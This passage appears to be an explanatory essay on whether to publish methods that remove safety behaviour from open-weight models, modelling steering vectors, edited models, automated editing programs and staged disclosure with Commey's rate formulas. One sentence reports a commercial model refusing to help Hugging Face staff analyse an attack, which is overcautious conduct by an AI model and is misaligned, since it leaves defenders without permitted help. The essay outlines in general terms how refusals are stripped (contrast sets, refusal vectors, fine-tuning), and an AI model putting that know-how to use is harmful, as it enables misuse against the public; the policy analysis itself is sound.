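The full model also includes benefits such as privacy and competition, and compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18% of the combinations, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release in 31%, open weights with safeguards in 44%, and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities. When Commey used a wider range of assumptions, the share for controlled access rose to 32%, and with a narrower range it fell to 8%. The calculation is stronger evidence that no policy is always best than that any particular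 policy is usually best.

### Safeguards that experts can remove

Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. They can still be worth having because they deter casual misuse.

Suppose a school's model writes informally by default, and pupils can change this only by editing its weights. Of 100 pupils who want a formal essay, perhaps two have the expertise to make the edit. The default keeps the rest from getting a formal essay from the model, so they give up or write it themselves.

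Safeguards also slow down defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found when a commercial model refused to analyse an attack. Commey assumes, as a baseline, that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the protection defenders would otherwise get from the model by 13%. Leaving aside differences in other benefits and in irreversible losses, safeguards are worthwhile if the misuse they prevent would do more harm than the lost protection would have averted. If misuse is very rare, the same safeguards may do more harm than good because there is little misuse to prevent.

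Deterrence also depends on how easily a casual user can find a version without the safeguards. If one of a school's 100 pupils edits the school's model and shares it, the other 99 can use that copy without knowing how to edit weights. Publishing an edited model therefore weakens the safeguards for everyone who can download it, even though the original is unchanged.

### Applying the model to steering

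Commey's paper doesn't discuss steering. The following application extends the formula to steering, using invented rates to show how large the effects might be.

Suppose the capability is an open-weight model without its refusals, and a skilled person with the weights needs a week on average to build a contrast set, compute a vector and test it. The rate is then 52 per year, so after one month, publishing a ready-made vector would add e^(−52/12) × q, or about 0.01q. Withholding the vector hardly affects this person, and it doesn't affect someone who lacks the technical skill to use it.

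Withholding an edited model, by contrast, has a large effect if nobody else publishes one. Someone who can only download a model and chat with it might take ten years on average to learn to edit one, if they learned at all. At that rate of 0.1 per year, publishing an edited model adds 0.99q to their expected capability after a month and 0.90q after a year.

But somebody else may publish an edited version. In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes add up. If other people take a month on average to release their own edited version, that route adds 12 a year, bringing the total rate to 12.1. The expected gain from the first group's release then falls to 0.36q after a month and almost nothing after a year. Withholding an edited copy of a popular model may therefore delay access by only a few weeks, or not at all if similar copies are already public. The delay could be much longer for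 a new kind of model that existing programs can't edit.

| Item withheld | Skilled people with the weights | People who can run code but not write it | People who can only use finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Recompute it | Lose a shortcut, unless a program is public | Couldn't use it anyway |
| Automated program | Write their own | Lose their main route | Have fewer edited models to choose from |
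| Edited model | Make their own | Make their own if a program is public | Lose access until someone else publishes one |

*Likely effect of withholding each item when the method is simple and already known.*

The vector is usually the least important of the three items to withhold, though a reusable patch like Han and Takahashi's is a partial exception. Automation matters more because it helps people who can run code but not write it, and they can then supply edited models to everyone else. Production of edited models rose after a free program automated the process, which is consistent with this.

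The calculation also shows why Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that someone else will publish. The rate of 12 results from other people's decisions to publish. Each of them can correctly say that withholding would gain only a few weeks, as long as the others keep publishing. If they all withheld, the rate for unskilled users would return to about 0.1.

### The case for open publication

Open publication is easiest to defend when everyone who could use a method for harm can already achieve the same result without it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) relies on this defence. It splits a steering vector into parts and reports that removing the parts related to refusal makes a model comply with more harmful requests. To use the method, an attacker would need access to the model's activations, a set of prompts labelled for safety, and the ability to change the model while it runs. Someone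 with all three could already remove safety behaviour more directly, for example by fine-tuning.

There is a good case for publishing a paper about a simple contrastive method, because skilled attackers gain little from it and other researchers can build on the method or find its mistakes. Hobbhahn and Chan add that publication brings newcomers into a field and encourages authors to check their work more carefully. The case is much weaker for releasing a program that automates every step, because its users no longer need the skills that were supposed to limit the danger.

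### When delay gives defenders time

Staged disclosure depends on a different fact, that someone can use the delay to put a defence in place. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders will finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the delay lasts τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year delay has a 70% chance of success. But if adversaries can recompute a steering vector in a week on average, λ is 52, and the chance of success is below 5% however long the delay.

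Delay therefore makes little sense for a simple vector from a public model. It makes more sense for a weakness in a hosted model, which the provider can patch, or in a model whose weights haven't been released yet, because the developer could still change the training or withhold the weights. Delay may also help defenders outside the laboratory if a new model is good at finding software flaws, because they can use it to fix their own programs first.

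Delaying publication isn't enough by itself. OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, and two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile. Commey recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches, so that useful work has to be done during the delay. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and a formal procedure for ruling on dangerous information. Such a procedure would at least make researchers explain to someone else why they were withholding a result.

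### When withholding can work

Withholding reduces harm only if many people would misuse a finished product but wouldn't make one themselves or find another. This is most plausible for an edited version of a new and very capable open-weight model, or for a program that makes such edits easy. These people may still do harm even if they lack technical skill, because a model that can plan a fraud or write malware supplies some of that skill. The gap between expert and casual attackers should therefore narrow as models improve.

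Withholding is also easier to reverse than publishing. A team that holds back an edited model can release it six months later if the risk turns out to be small, but it can't retrieve copies of a published model if the risk turns out to be large. This is a good reason to wait when the team is very unsure how many people would misuse the model, provided that waiting doesn't hinder defenders too much.

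A team that withholds a method or vector can hinder defenders and other scientists less by sharing it privately with people whose identity and purpose it has verified. Private sharing is slower than a public download and favours researchers with good connections, which was also a weakness of the trusted networks that interpretability researchers discussed in 2023.

There is still little evidence that casual users would cause serious harm with a ready-made model whose safety behaviour has been removed, and no one knows how many downloads of such models came from people who couldn't have edited a model themselves. Withholding also has little effect unless it is common, and rules for researchers won't cover everyone who publishes these models.
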